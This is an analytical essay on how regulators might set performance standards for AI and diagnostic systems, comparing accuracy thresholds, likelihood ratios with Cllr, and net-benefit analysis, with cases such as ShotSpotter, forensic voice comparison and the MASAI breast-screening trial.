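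New York City's contract for ShotSpotter shows what can happen without a second limit. ShotSpotter uses more than 2,000 microphones to listen for gunfire. Software classifies each suspicious sound, a company employee reviews it, and the company alerts the police if it still seems to be a gunshot. From 2022 the contract required ShotSpotter to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covered. The company calls this a "90% accuracy standard", according to TipRanks' *SoundThinking calls conclusions in NYC Comptroller audit report misleading*.

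The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) gives the formula:

score = alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed).

ShotSpotter's score resembles sensitivity, but it counts every alert as a success, while sensitivity would count only the alerts that were really gunfire. False alarms therefore raise the score. In February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and failed to report 30 confirmed shootings, which gave it a score of 78%. If it had also sent 165 false alerts for backfiring cars, it would have scored 270 out of 300 and met the 90% target.

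The auditors compared alerts with what officers found on arrival. In the months they sampled, officers confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings. June 2023 was typical:

| Outcome | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

Officers spent about 427 hours that month investigating alerts they did not confirm. ShotSpotter still scored above 90% in all five boroughs throughout the first half of 2023.

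The police department and the company both rejected the comparison. The company said the audit focused on the wrong metrics, Smart Cities Dive reported. The police argued that an alert without evidence is not necessarily false, because a gunman may leave no shell casings or witnesses and later investigation may confirm a shooting. This is a fair objection, since the share of real gunfire among the June alerts could be anywhere from 13% to 95%, depending on how many of the 771 unconfirmed alerts were genuine. But the police do not record later confirmations, so they cannot show that the true figure is near the top of that range.

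The same uncertainty affects detection. With 940 alerts, ShotSpotter could miss 104 shootings and still score 90% under the contract's formula, whether or not the unconfirmed alerts were real. If only the 122 confirmed alerts were real, it would have detected 54% of shootings. If all the unconfirmed ones were real too, it would have detected just under 90%.

Adding a limit on specificity would be hard. The negative cases are all the sounds a microphone picks up that are not gunshots, and the company would largely control that count because it dismisses most recorded sounds before the police hear of them. A minimum share of confirmed alerts would be easier to check if the police tracked the outcome of each alert. The police told the auditors that they were open to a better standard but that nobody had recommended one.

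### One model, two verdicts

Paired limits apply to a system at one operating threshold. In the worked example of 10,000 people, the high threshold gave 60% sensitivity and 99.7% specificity, and the middle one gave 90% and 97%. The same model would therefore fail IDx-DR's goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity at the high threshold but meet them at the middle one.

This is a weakness only if the certificate is meant to describe the model itself. Patients encounter the model at a particular setting, and the two copies would treat them very differently. The paired limits also reject the setting that an accuracy standard rated highest. But the certificate has to specify the threshold and lapse if the developer changes it. The developer must also choose the threshold before the trial, as IDx-DR's developer did. Otherwise it could search the results for a setting that happened to pass.

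A more serious problem is that two fixed minimums imply a view about which errors are worse, and the view may not be consistent. Imagine three systems tested on 1,000 people, 200 of whom have retinopathy, under the same goals of 85% and 82.5%:

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases missed | False alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 82.5% | 30 | 140 | Pass |
| B | 84% | 99% | 32 | 8 | Fail |
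| C | 99% | 82% | 2 | 144 | Fail |

System B misses two more people than A but raises 132 fewer false alarms. Preferring A to B makes sense only if one missed case is worse than 66 false alarms. System C finds 28 more people than A but raises four more false alarms. Preferring A to C makes sense only if one false alarm is worse than seven missed cases, so no single view of the harms supports choosing A in both comparisons.

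A defender of paired limits could answer that they are meant to protect two groups of people, not to rank systems. The minimum sensitivity guarantees people with the disease a certain chance that the test will find it, and the minimum specificity gives people without it some protection from false alarms, so a developer cannot sacrifice one group for the other. That is a good reason to refuse a system with very low sensitivity or specificity, and it explains why ShotSpotter's contract needed a second limit. It is a much weaker reason to refuse B and C, which each miss one minimum by a point or less and do far better than A on the other. To approve them, a regulator would have to say how many false alarms it would accept to find one more case.

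## The case for measuring how much a result should change belief

Separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity still require a system to answer yes or no. Many forensic statisticians think it should report a likelihood ratio for each case instead. For two voice recordings, this ratio is how many times more probable the observed sounds are if the same person is speaking in both than if different people are. The court combines the ratio with the rest of the evidence, and validation has to show that the system's ratios neither overstate nor understate the strength of the voice evidence.

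Two replies to PCAST set out this view. Morrison, Kaye and colleagues (2016), in *A comment on the PCAST report*, welcomed PCAST's demand for testing under the conditions of real casework. They objected to its two-stage procedure, in which an examiner first declares a match or a non-match and then reports how often such declarations are right and wrong. (Kaye is the critic of PCAST's 5% rule.)

### What a match leaves out

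Most comparison methods produce a score on a continuous scale. Suppose that scores average 70 for pairs from the same source and 50 for pairs from different sources, and that both groups follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the system declares a match above 60, it is right about 84% of the time for each group. A match is then 5.3 times as probable for a same-source pair as for a different-source pair, whatever the score behind it. The ratio for the score itself can be very different:

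| Score | Declaration | Likelihood ratio of the declaration | Likelihood ratio of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Non-match | 0.19 | 0.8 |
| 61 | Match | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| 80 | Match | 5.3 | 55 |

Scores of 59 and 61 provide nearly the same weak evidence, yet they lead to firm, opposite declarations. Morrison, Kaye and colleagues call this a "cliff-edge effect". For a score of 80, the declaration also understates the strength of the evidence about tenfold.

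A yes-or-no answer has the advantage that testers can measure its error rates by counting. To assign a ratio to a single score, they need to know the shape of both curves, including the tails, where they have few test cases. In this example, a score of 100 would get a ratio of almost 3,000, but that figure depends heavily on the assumption that scores follow a normal curve.

### Leaving the odds to the court

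The other reply, *Finding the way forward for forensic science in the US* (Evett, Berger and colleagues, 2017), is mainly about which questions belong to the scientist and which to the jury. A scientist can say how probable the observations are if the suspect left the mark and how probable they are if someone else did. Whether the suspect left it depends on alibis, witnesses and everything else the jury hears, so Evett and colleagues reserve that question for the jury.

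Suppose a voice comparison gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000. If the other evidence makes the odds even, the probability that the suspect is the speaker rises to 99.9%. If the suspect is one of 10,000 possible callers and no other evidence points to them, it rises only to about 9%. The ratio is correct in both cases, and the system cannot determine which case applies.

The ratio still depends on some facts about the case. Evett and colleagues give the example of a DNA profile that is more common in some ethnic groups than in others. A credible witness's description of the offender's appearance affects how probable the profile would be if someone else had left the sample. An expert therefore has to tell the court which population of alternative suspects the ratio is based on.

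### Calibration

*Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) explains that a well-calibrated system produces a likelihood ratio of 20 twenty times as often when the first hypothesis is true as when its rival is. Evett and colleagues compare an expert to a weather forecaster who gives an 80% chance of sun. Rain the next day does not make the forecast wrong, but a long record of forecasts can show whether the forecaster's percentages are reliable.

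Thirteen specialists contributed to *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021), which gives the fullest guidance on how to check this. It recommends that every system end with a calibration model, which learns from pairs with known answers how to convert raw scores into ratios. The model can correct ratios that are all too high or too low, or all too far from 1 or too close to it. Testers then run the system on pairs of recordings from speakers who were not in its training data, without indicating which pairs share a speaker.

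### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

To score the results, Morrison and colleagues recommend the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-source pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over different-source pairs].

A lower Cllr is better, and a perfect system would score 0. A system that always answers LR = 1 gives the court no information. The penalty for each of its answers is log₂(2), which is 1, so both means are 1 and its Cllr is also 1.

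Cllr penalizes strong errors far more than weak ones. A different-source pair that gets a ratio of 1,000 contributes log₂(1,001), or about 10 bits, to the mean for different-source pairs. A ratio of 2 is also wrong in direction but contributes only 1.6 bits. An error count would record each as one false positive. The system that always answers "no" also scores badly if its ratios express any confidence. If it reported a ratio of 1/1,000 for every pair, each same-source pair would contribute about 10 bits and each different-source pair almost nothing, for a Cllr of about 5.

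Cllr also penalises exaggeration by a system whose yes-or-no answers stay the same. Take the medical system with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Its positive results deserve a ratio of 30 and its negative results a ratio of 1/9.7, but its developer could attach other numbers to them:

| Ratio reported for a positive | Ratio reported for a negative | Cllr |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 1/9.7 | 0.34 |
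| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1.30 |

Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are identical in all four rows, but the correct ratios get the best score, and a developer who claims a ratio of a million does worse than one whose system always answers 1. Statisticians call a measure with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) points out that Cllr is binary cross-entropy, a measure AI developers already commonly use, calculated with even prior odds.

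### A shared test of voice comparison systems

Several laboratories have tested their systems on forensic_eval_01, a set of recordings that reproduces the conditions of a real case. It provides 423 recordings of 105 speakers for training and 223 recordings of 61 other speakers for testing. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) collects the results. The eight published Cllr values range from 0.208 to 0.674, so every system did better than one that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1, which would score 1.

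For some of these results, Van Lierop and colleagues also give the Cllr that the system would have had with the best possible calibration. What remains is the cost of failing to tell speakers apart, and the difference is the cost of getting the size of the ratios wrong. Four of the results show how much the balance can vary:

| Cllr | Cost of failing to tell speakers apart | Cost of poor calibration |
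|---|---|---|
| 0.208 | 0.098 | 0.110 |
| 0.246 | 0.189 | 0.057 |
| 0.593 | 0.198 | 0.395 |
| 0.674 | 0.658 | 0.016 |

The last two systems have similar Cllr values for different reasons. The one that scored 0.593 separates speakers about as well as the one that scored 0.246. Two thirds of the 0.593 comes from poor calibration, which the developer could probably reduce without changing the rest of the system. The one that scored 0.674 is well calibrated but separates speakers poorly. (The split slightly overstates how well the systems tell speakers apart, because it works out the best calibration from the test answers.) Poor calibration also affects other kinds of forensic evidence. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) attributes 70% of the Cllr in a study of glass fragments to it.

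Another test in the same review compared telephone calls with police interviews. It used 111 same-speaker pairs and 9,720 different-speaker pairs, and had a Cllr of 0.261. A system that always answered "different speakers" would have been 98.9% accurate on those pairs. Cllr averages each group separately before combining the two averages, so the 111 same-speaker pairs together count as much as the 9,720 different-speaker pairs.

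### What ISO 21043 requires

The International Organization for Standardization adopted part of this position in ISO 21043-4, its June 2025 standard for interpreting forensic evidence. When examiners weigh competing accounts, ISO (2025) requires them to consider at least two propositions and specify them before the analysis. Examiners who compare items must account for how rare the observed features are in the relevant population, and they may not address guilt or innocence.

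The standard does not require Cllr, or even a number. It accepts categorical opinions as well as likelihood ratios, and lets examiners assign probabilities by judgement instead of a statistical model. Its general requirements state that validation studies "should" support a method, which in standards is a recommendation. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) gives advice on meeting the standard with calibrated likelihood ratios, but a laboratory can also meet it in other ways.

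*Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023), which argues on behalf of experts who compare voices by listening and by acoustic measurement, rejects the idea that there is only one acceptable way to validate a method. It proposes testing the competence of the human expert. The 2021 consensus does not rule this out, since it covers only systems that produce numerical ratios. Evett and colleagues also want to test human experts, but on how much weight they give the evidence, with feedback after each test. There is less reason to exempt an AI system that already produces scores.

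### Finding data that match the case

Cllr measures performance only on the recordings in the test. Morrison and colleagues therefore want test pairs that reflect the speakers and conditions in the case, including background noise, the telephone line and the length of the recordings. An expert who can find neither suitable data nor an existing validation close enough to rely on should not compare the recordings.

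This rule is demanding, but results from other fields suggest it is necessary. Van Lierop and colleagues list a study that used seven years of European proficiency tests to assess automated face comparison. Its best Cllr was 0.12 on the 2011 test and 1.662 on the 2020 test, so ratios that were highly informative on one set of faces were worse than no information on another.

Somebody also has to decide whether the data are close enough, which Morrison and colleagues admit is a subjective judgement. They argue that experts should make this judgement at the start, when it is less open to bias than a direct opinion on whether the voices match, and should describe the data to the court so that another expert can challenge the choice. Evett and colleagues argue that judgement is unavoidable because "the perfect database never exists". PCAST's error rates depend just as much on the choice of test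 cases, but a ratio calculated for one particular pair of voices looks more specific to the case than a general error rate does, so a court may be slower to question it.

The consensus offers one check on individual results. Testers show all the ratios from the validation on a Tippett plot and compare the ratio from the case with them. If the validation produced ratios between 1/1,000 and 100 and the case produces 10,000, the likely explanation is a mistake, such as test data from the wrong population.

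A regulator has a harder problem than a court, because it must certify a system before anyone knows which cases the system will be used on. Morrison and colleagues allow experts to validate a system in advance for conditions they expect, as long as someone checks that each new case is similar enough to those conditions. A certificate based on this approach would list the conditions it covers, and users would have to avoid using the system on cases outside them.

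### Misreading a ratio

Likelihood ratios are easy to misread, even for professionals. Evett and colleagues quote a guide to DNA statistics for American defence lawyers, which described a DNA mixture as "4.73 quadrillion times more likely" to have come from the suspect and the victim than from an unknown person and the victim. The ratio meant that the profile was that many times more likely to appear if the suspect and the victim were the sources than if an unknown person and the victim were. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

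Mistaking the ratio for the odds that the suspect is the speaker may do little harm when the ratio is in the quadrillions, but it can be serious when the ratio is 1,000. A juror who makes this mistake has in effect assumed even odds before considering the evidence. In the example with 10,000 possible callers, that juror would be 99.9% sure when the evidence supports only 9%.

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, advises experts to warn that observations can be more probable under one proposition than another without that proposition being more likely to be true, since this also depends on the other evidence. The warning is accurate, but jurors must still work out for themselves what to do with the likelihood ratio.

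People can misread yes-or-no answers too. The court in *Chester* misread a false positive rate by confusing the probability of the evidence with the probability of the hypothesis. So the risk of misreading gives little reason to prefer error rates, though it weakens the claim that a well-calibrated system will lead to well-calibrated verdicts.

### How low Cllr should be

Morrison and colleagues argue that the only logically justified pass mark for Cllr is 1. A well-calibrated system with a Cllr of 0.9 gives likelihood ratios close to 1, which are weak evidence, but weak evidence can add up. Five independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 243, which a court would lose if it excluded each piece for being weak.

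Passing this mark does not prove that a system is well calibrated. The system that scored 0.593 on forensic_eval_01 passes easily despite its calibration error. Morrison and colleagues tell experts to also check the Tippett plot for signs of poor calibration, and to stop if they find any. They do not say how much error is too much, so the expert has to judge that too.

A regulator that wanted a stricter figure would have little to base it on. Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated likelihood-ratio systems to learn what a good Cllr is. The 80 publications that reported a Cllr showed no clear pattern, because results varied so much with the type of evidence and the dataset. They recommend that laboratories test their systems on shared public datasets, which would help compare systems but wouldn't establish what Cllr is good enough.

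Cllr is also a single number, and it hides some of the same information that accuracy does. In the medical example, the system that exaggerated its ratios to 1,000 scored 0.65. Morrison and colleagues illustrate a weak but well-calibrated system with a score of 0.698. A buyer who saw only these figures would prefer the system that exaggerated. Cllr also gives equal weight to ratios that wrongly implicate someone and ratios that wrongly clear them, which Van Lierop and colleagues note is debatable in criminal justice. Unlike accuracy, though, Cllr reflects how strongly the system favored each answer. It also needs no operating threshold, and filling the test with easy negatives can improve only the half of the score that depends on negatives.

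The argument for a pass mark of 1 depends on a court weighing each ratio against other evidence. An automatic border gate has to open or stay shut, often based on one comparison, and a face-matching system with a Cllr of 0.9 would be a poor basis for that decision. A regulator could reasonably demand a much lower Cllr for the gate, but to set the limit it would need to know how much harm each kind of mistake does.

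## The case for judging a system by the consequences of its errors

Decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, can be used to weigh one kind of mistake against another. Its proponents argue that a system's performance can't be judged without knowing what people will do with its answers. A false alarm that leads to surgery does much more harm than one that leads to a second photograph, even if the same system produces both at the same rate. A regulator should therefore compare the total good and harm that follow from a system's answers with what would happen without the system.

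### Putting both errors on one scale

*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a radiotherapy study, traces the basic formula to the philosopher Charles Peirce. The formula multiplies the number of true positives by the benefit of each, subtracts the number of false positives multiplied by the harm of each, and divides the result by the number of cases. Nobody can measure the benefit of finding a cancer or the harm of a needless biopsy, but comparing systems requires only the ratio between them, which people reveal when they say how likely a disease would have to be before they would act.

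Suppose that acting on an ill person does an amount of good B, compared with not acting, and acting on a healthy person does an amount of harm H. If the probability of disease is p, acting has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. A clinician is indifferent about acting when the two are equal, so

H / B = p / (1 − p).

A system tested on n people does TP × B of good and FP × H of harm. Dividing the difference by n and by B gives its net benefit:

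net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p).

Here p is the "threshold probability", which expresses a judgement about relative harm. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives the example of a urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That is a threshold probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the urologist regards delaying one such diagnosis as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

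Take 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, and two systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
| True positives | 90 | 60 |
| False positives | 180 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 81% | 91.5% |
| Net benefit at p = 10% | 0.070 | 0.055 |
| Net benefit at p = 25% | 0.030 | 0.045 |

A net benefit of 0.070 is as good as finding 70 ill people per 1,000 with no false alarms. System A is better at a threshold probability of 10%, but System B is better at 25%, where a missed case is only three times as bad as a false alarm. System B is more accurate in both cases. System A finds 30 more ill people than System B but raises 135 more false alarms, or 4.5 for each extra person found. The ranking therefore switches at a threshold probability of about 18%, where a missed case is 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

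Accuracy is a special case of net benefit. It equals net benefit at a threshold probability of 50%, plus the share of people who are healthy. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, conclude that accuracy is only suitable when both kinds of error are equally harmful. They point out that in prostate cancer screening, a missed cancer can kill, while a false positive can lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, and few patients would consider these harms equal.

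Net benefit also resolves the puzzle of the three retinopathy systems tested against separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity. At every threshold probability from 1.5% to 87.5%, both systems that failed have a higher net benefit than the one that passed. To agree with the verdicts, someone would need a threshold outside that range, which would mean holding very unusual views about harm.

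### Comparing a system with no system

A system also has to do better than treating everyone or treating nobody. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. A yes-or-no test beats both alternatives if the threshold probability lies between the chance of disease after a negative result and the chance of disease after a positive one.

Those chances are 0.2% and 11.5% for DERM and melanoma, based on the counts in NHS England's white paper. DERM is therefore worth using for anyone willing to examine nine patients to find one melanoma, but not more than about 450, and this range is a far more useful description of DERM than its accuracy.

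Some tests with high sensitivity fail this comparison. Vickers and colleagues imagine 100 men with raised levels of PSA, a blood protein linked to prostate cancer, 25 of whom have a dangerous form of the disease. A new marker is positive in 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25, so its sensitivity is 88%. At a threshold probability of 10%, using the marker would leave patients slightly worse off than giving every man a biopsy, with a net benefit of 0.164 compared with 0.167. At 20%, the marker is better, with a net benefit of 0.095 compared with 0.063.

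Because people disagree about the right threshold probability, researchers plot net benefit across a range of thresholds, producing a decision curve. The urologist in the example sets the range at 5% to 20%. Below 5%, the risk of cancer would be close to the 4% risk of infection from the biopsy, and above 20%, few patients would refuse a biopsy. If one option is best across the whole range, doctors can adopt it without agreeing on an exact threshold. The marker is best only above about 11%, so its value depends on the patient's preferences.

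Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, warn against finding the threshold at which a model does well and then recommending it. The range of thresholds has to be based on the harms of errors. A regulator certifying a system should therefore set the range before it sees the developer's results.

### Which measures to report

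In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assess 32 performance measures for models that estimate a patient's probability of disease. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the review in 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*. The review applies two tests to each measure. The measure should be "proper", as Cllr is, meaning that wrong probabilities are never expected to score better than the correct ones. It should also either describe only statistical performance or correctly account for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures pass both tests, 14 pass one, and the F1 score, a popular average of sensitivity and positive predictive value, passes neither.

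The review recommends four things for every model:

- the area under the ROC curve, a measure of ranking
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted probabilities with how often the disease occurred
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease

Van Calster and colleagues advise against accuracy, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) and F1. They accept sensitivity and specificity as descriptive measures, but only alongside the four measures they recommend. They also reject rules such as "at least 90% sensitivity", because the threshold probability needed to reach 90% varies with the model and the patients. One hospital might have to use a threshold of 3% risk of cancer and another 20%, with no medical reason for the difference.

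One worked example is ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant so that surgeons can choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Among 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, ADNEX found 414 of these tumours but also flagged 164 women with benign ones. Its accuracy was 79% and its net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving everyone advanced surgery. That small difference reflects 296 women with benign tumours spared advanced surgery and 20 cancers missed, or about 15 women spared per missed cancer. A 10% threshold requires at least nine women to be spared for each cancer missed.

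ADNEX also shows how an accuracy rule can penalize an improvement. The model underestimated risk, and 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities, every strictly proper measure improved, while accuracy and most other summary measures based on yes-or-no answers became markedly worse. The correction raised the probabilities, which put more women above the 10% threshold and produced more false positives. A developer who had to meet an accuracy threshold would have had a reason not to make the correction.

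Flores and colleagues disagree with the review about the area under the ROC curve. They accept it for allocating a limited number of places, such as intensive care beds, where only the ranking matters. They object to using it where each decision is independent because, they argue, it weights errors according to the model's own scores, so the assumed harm of missing a cancer in effect depends on the model. Van Calster and colleagues reply to similar criticism that the area measures ranking and was never meant to reflect the consequences of errors. The dispute matters little for a regulator, because Van Calster and colleagues also write that no value of the area is high enough to show that a model is useful.

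Developers mostly use other measures. Flores and colleagues had a language model review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at the two conferences outside healthcare, where more than half of the relevant papers used it.

Flores and colleagues propose a measure for cases where experts disagree about the threshold. They start from the Brier score, a standard measure that averages the squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counted as 0 or 1. This is equivalent to averaging the cost of errors over every threshold probability from 0% to 100%. Critics objected that no doctor would consider most of those thresholds, so Flores and colleagues restrict the average to a plausible range. In effect, they move any prediction outside the range to its nearest end, because differences beyond that end could not change a decision.

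Judging models by the consequences of their errors can reverse their ranking. Guidelines for giving tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer, have used risk thresholds of 1.66%, 2% and 3%. Of four models compared, one tuned to decisions at 2% had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. When the score was restricted to thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, the same model had the best, 0.000545 against 0.000662. A regulator using the ordinary score would have rejected the model most useful for deciding who should get tamoxifen.

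### Why some want trials

Net benefit estimates what would happen if people acted on a system's answers as intended. Vickers and colleagues admit that people may not do so. For example, an anxious doctor may order a biopsy despite a low predicted risk. Vickers and colleagues therefore suggest adding studies of what doctors do and how patients fare.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can predict well after deployment and still harm patients, through self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will die even with treatment, so doctors stop treating them. The patients die, and the predictions look correct. Comparing predictions with outcomes cannot reveal this harm, because the predictions changed the outcomes. The stronger version of the consequentialist position therefore requires randomised trials that compare patients whose doctors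 use the system with patients whose doctors do not.

### The MASAI trial

The leading example is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in European screening programmes, but many countries are short of radiologists. MASAI tested whether AI could identify which mammograms need a second reader.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, roughly the top tenth. The program also marked suspicious areas, which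 radiologists were told to view only after reading the image themselves. The women did not know which group they were in. The radiologists did, but they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last one. They tend to be more aggressive, and many are cancers that screening missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

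| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers with seven more false positives and 44% fewer readings. Almost anyone would prefer it, however they compare the harm of a missed cancer with that of a false positive, so nobody has to settle on a threshold probability.

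The result for interval cancers is less decisive. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "12 per cent fewer" of them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The difference could easily be due to chance, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, calls it nonsignificant. The trial did show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, which was its goal.

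The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because the trial counted a cancer as missed only if it appeared as an interval cancer. Finding more cancers at screening therefore raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its 338 cancers found at screening would still have given a sensitivity of 78.4%. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from chance, the other 65 were probably cancers that would have surfaced later or would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues have evidence against the more worrying possibility, that the extra cancers were harmless, since most were small invasive ones and the least dangerous type of early growth did not increase. Only longer follow-up could show whether fewer women die.

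Even so, MASAI measured how radiologists and software work together, including whether radiologists became careless when the program gave a low score, which no test on stored images could do. Its results are therefore specific to the arrangement it tested, which used one version of one program, images from one make of machine, and mostly experienced radiologists. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a later study, notes that the gains depend on the AI tool and how a clinic fits it into screening.

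### Who sets the exchange rate

Vickers and colleagues would have researchers with clinical knowledge set the range of threshold probabilities. They argue that patients should help decide about their own care but need not help set the range, because a wide enough range already covers the differences among patients.

That works when one system is best throughout. But the range can be very wide. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon would accept 19 needless advanced operations to treat one cancer, and at 40%, only one and a half. The ranking of systems A and B would reverse well inside that range, so a regulator that had to choose between them would have to favor some clinicians' thresholds over others'.

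European law mostly leaves this choice to developers. The AI Act requires them to justify their performance measures, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that it does not define what counts as a justification, and they expect the technical standards now in preparation not to cover such questions. A developer could then pick the exchange rate that makes its product look best. The regulator could prevent this by publishing a range of permitted rates, set after consulting patients as well as doctors. The public could then debate that range, as Levy and Perl want it to debate acceptable failure rates.

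### Weighing deaths against appointments

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise the more basic objection that any exchange rate assumes a death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, an assumption some ethicists reject.

Defenders of this approach usually reply that choosing between systems implies a rate of exchange between errors, even if nobody states it. A hospital that chooses System B over System A gives up 30 diagnoses to avoid 135 false alarms, or one diagnosis for every 4.5 false alarms. MASAI also implies a rate. Its 20% margin would have allowed up to 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, while AI-supported reading saved about 92,000 readings per 100,000 women. At its limit, the margin would have allowed one more interval cancer for about every 2,600 readings saved.

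This reply is convincing against anyone who thinks a pass mark is neutral, but less so as a defence of net benefit, because the rate implied by a decision may not be one that anybody would endorse. Net benefit is also a total, so it hides who bears the harm. At a threshold probability of 25%, System B has the higher net benefit although it misses 40 of the 100 ill patients, and those 40 gain nothing from the false alarms that others were spared. A regulator could meet this objection by keeping a modest minimum for sensitivity and using net benefit to choose among the systems that reach it.

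### Trials of software that keeps changing

MASAI enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. It needed about 100,000 women because interval cancers are rare. Developers now replace many AI models every few months, so a rule requiring such a trial for each version would certify only obsolete software.

Hernström and colleagues published MASAI's detection results a year before the interval-cancer results. Large studies without randomisation can produce evidence even sooner. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, describes a German study of 463,094 women in which screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, against 5.7 without it. The similarity to MASAI is reassuring, but without randomisation the women or the radiologists in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

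A workable compromise would be to require a trial for a new use of AI, such as letting software decide which mammograms only one radiologist reads, and to check later versions for net benefit on stored images. This assumes radiologists would respond to the new version much as they did to the old one, which is reasonable for a small update to a scoring program but much less so for a replacement that writes its own reports.

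### When nobody learns the truth

Calculating net benefit requires counting true and false positives. In medicine, a biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows whether a positive was correct. In criminal justice, this often never becomes known, and no court would randomise verdicts to find out. A conviction does not prove that a fingerprint match was correct, and a court that detains a defendant cannot learn whether that person would have offended if released.

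Laboratory tests on samples with known sources can measure a method's sensitivity and false positive rate, but calculating net benefit also requires the share of real cases in which the suspect is the source, which is unknown. Moreover, the threshold probability applies to the verdict, which the jury reaches after hearing all the evidence. That threshold is 91% if convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Applying it to a single voice comparison would discard useful evidence, which is the objection supporters of likelihood ratios make to any cutoff.

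Partial knowledge of a system's accuracy is sometimes enough to judge it when its results lead directly to an action. Of ShotSpotter's 940 alerts in June 2023, between 13% and 95% were real gunfire. Even at 13%, answering them has a positive net benefit for a police force that is willing to send officers to eight alerts to reach one shooting, provided nobody would have phoned in those shootings anyway.

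## The case for declared performance and continued monitoring

Lawmakers can also require each developer to state how well its system performs a particular task, justify that level, and keep measuring it once people start using the system, rather than set a performance figure themselves. The regulator then examines the justification and steps in if performance falls short. Supporters doubt that any legislature could choose the right figure for every use of AI. They also doubt that tests before sale reveal enough, and IDx-DR's trouble producing results at the German hospital gives them some support.

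### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their life. Developers must also declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include those for listed sensitive uses in areas such as education and law enforcement, and AI in products that already need an outside assessor's approval under EU safety law, such as MRI scanners.

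Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that Annex IV of the Act requires developers to record which metrics they used, why those metrics suit the system, and how accurate they expect it to be, both overall and for particular people or groups. Most developers then assess their own compliance. After the sale, national authorities monitor the market and can impose fines of up to €15 million. The organisations that use a system must also monitor its performance.

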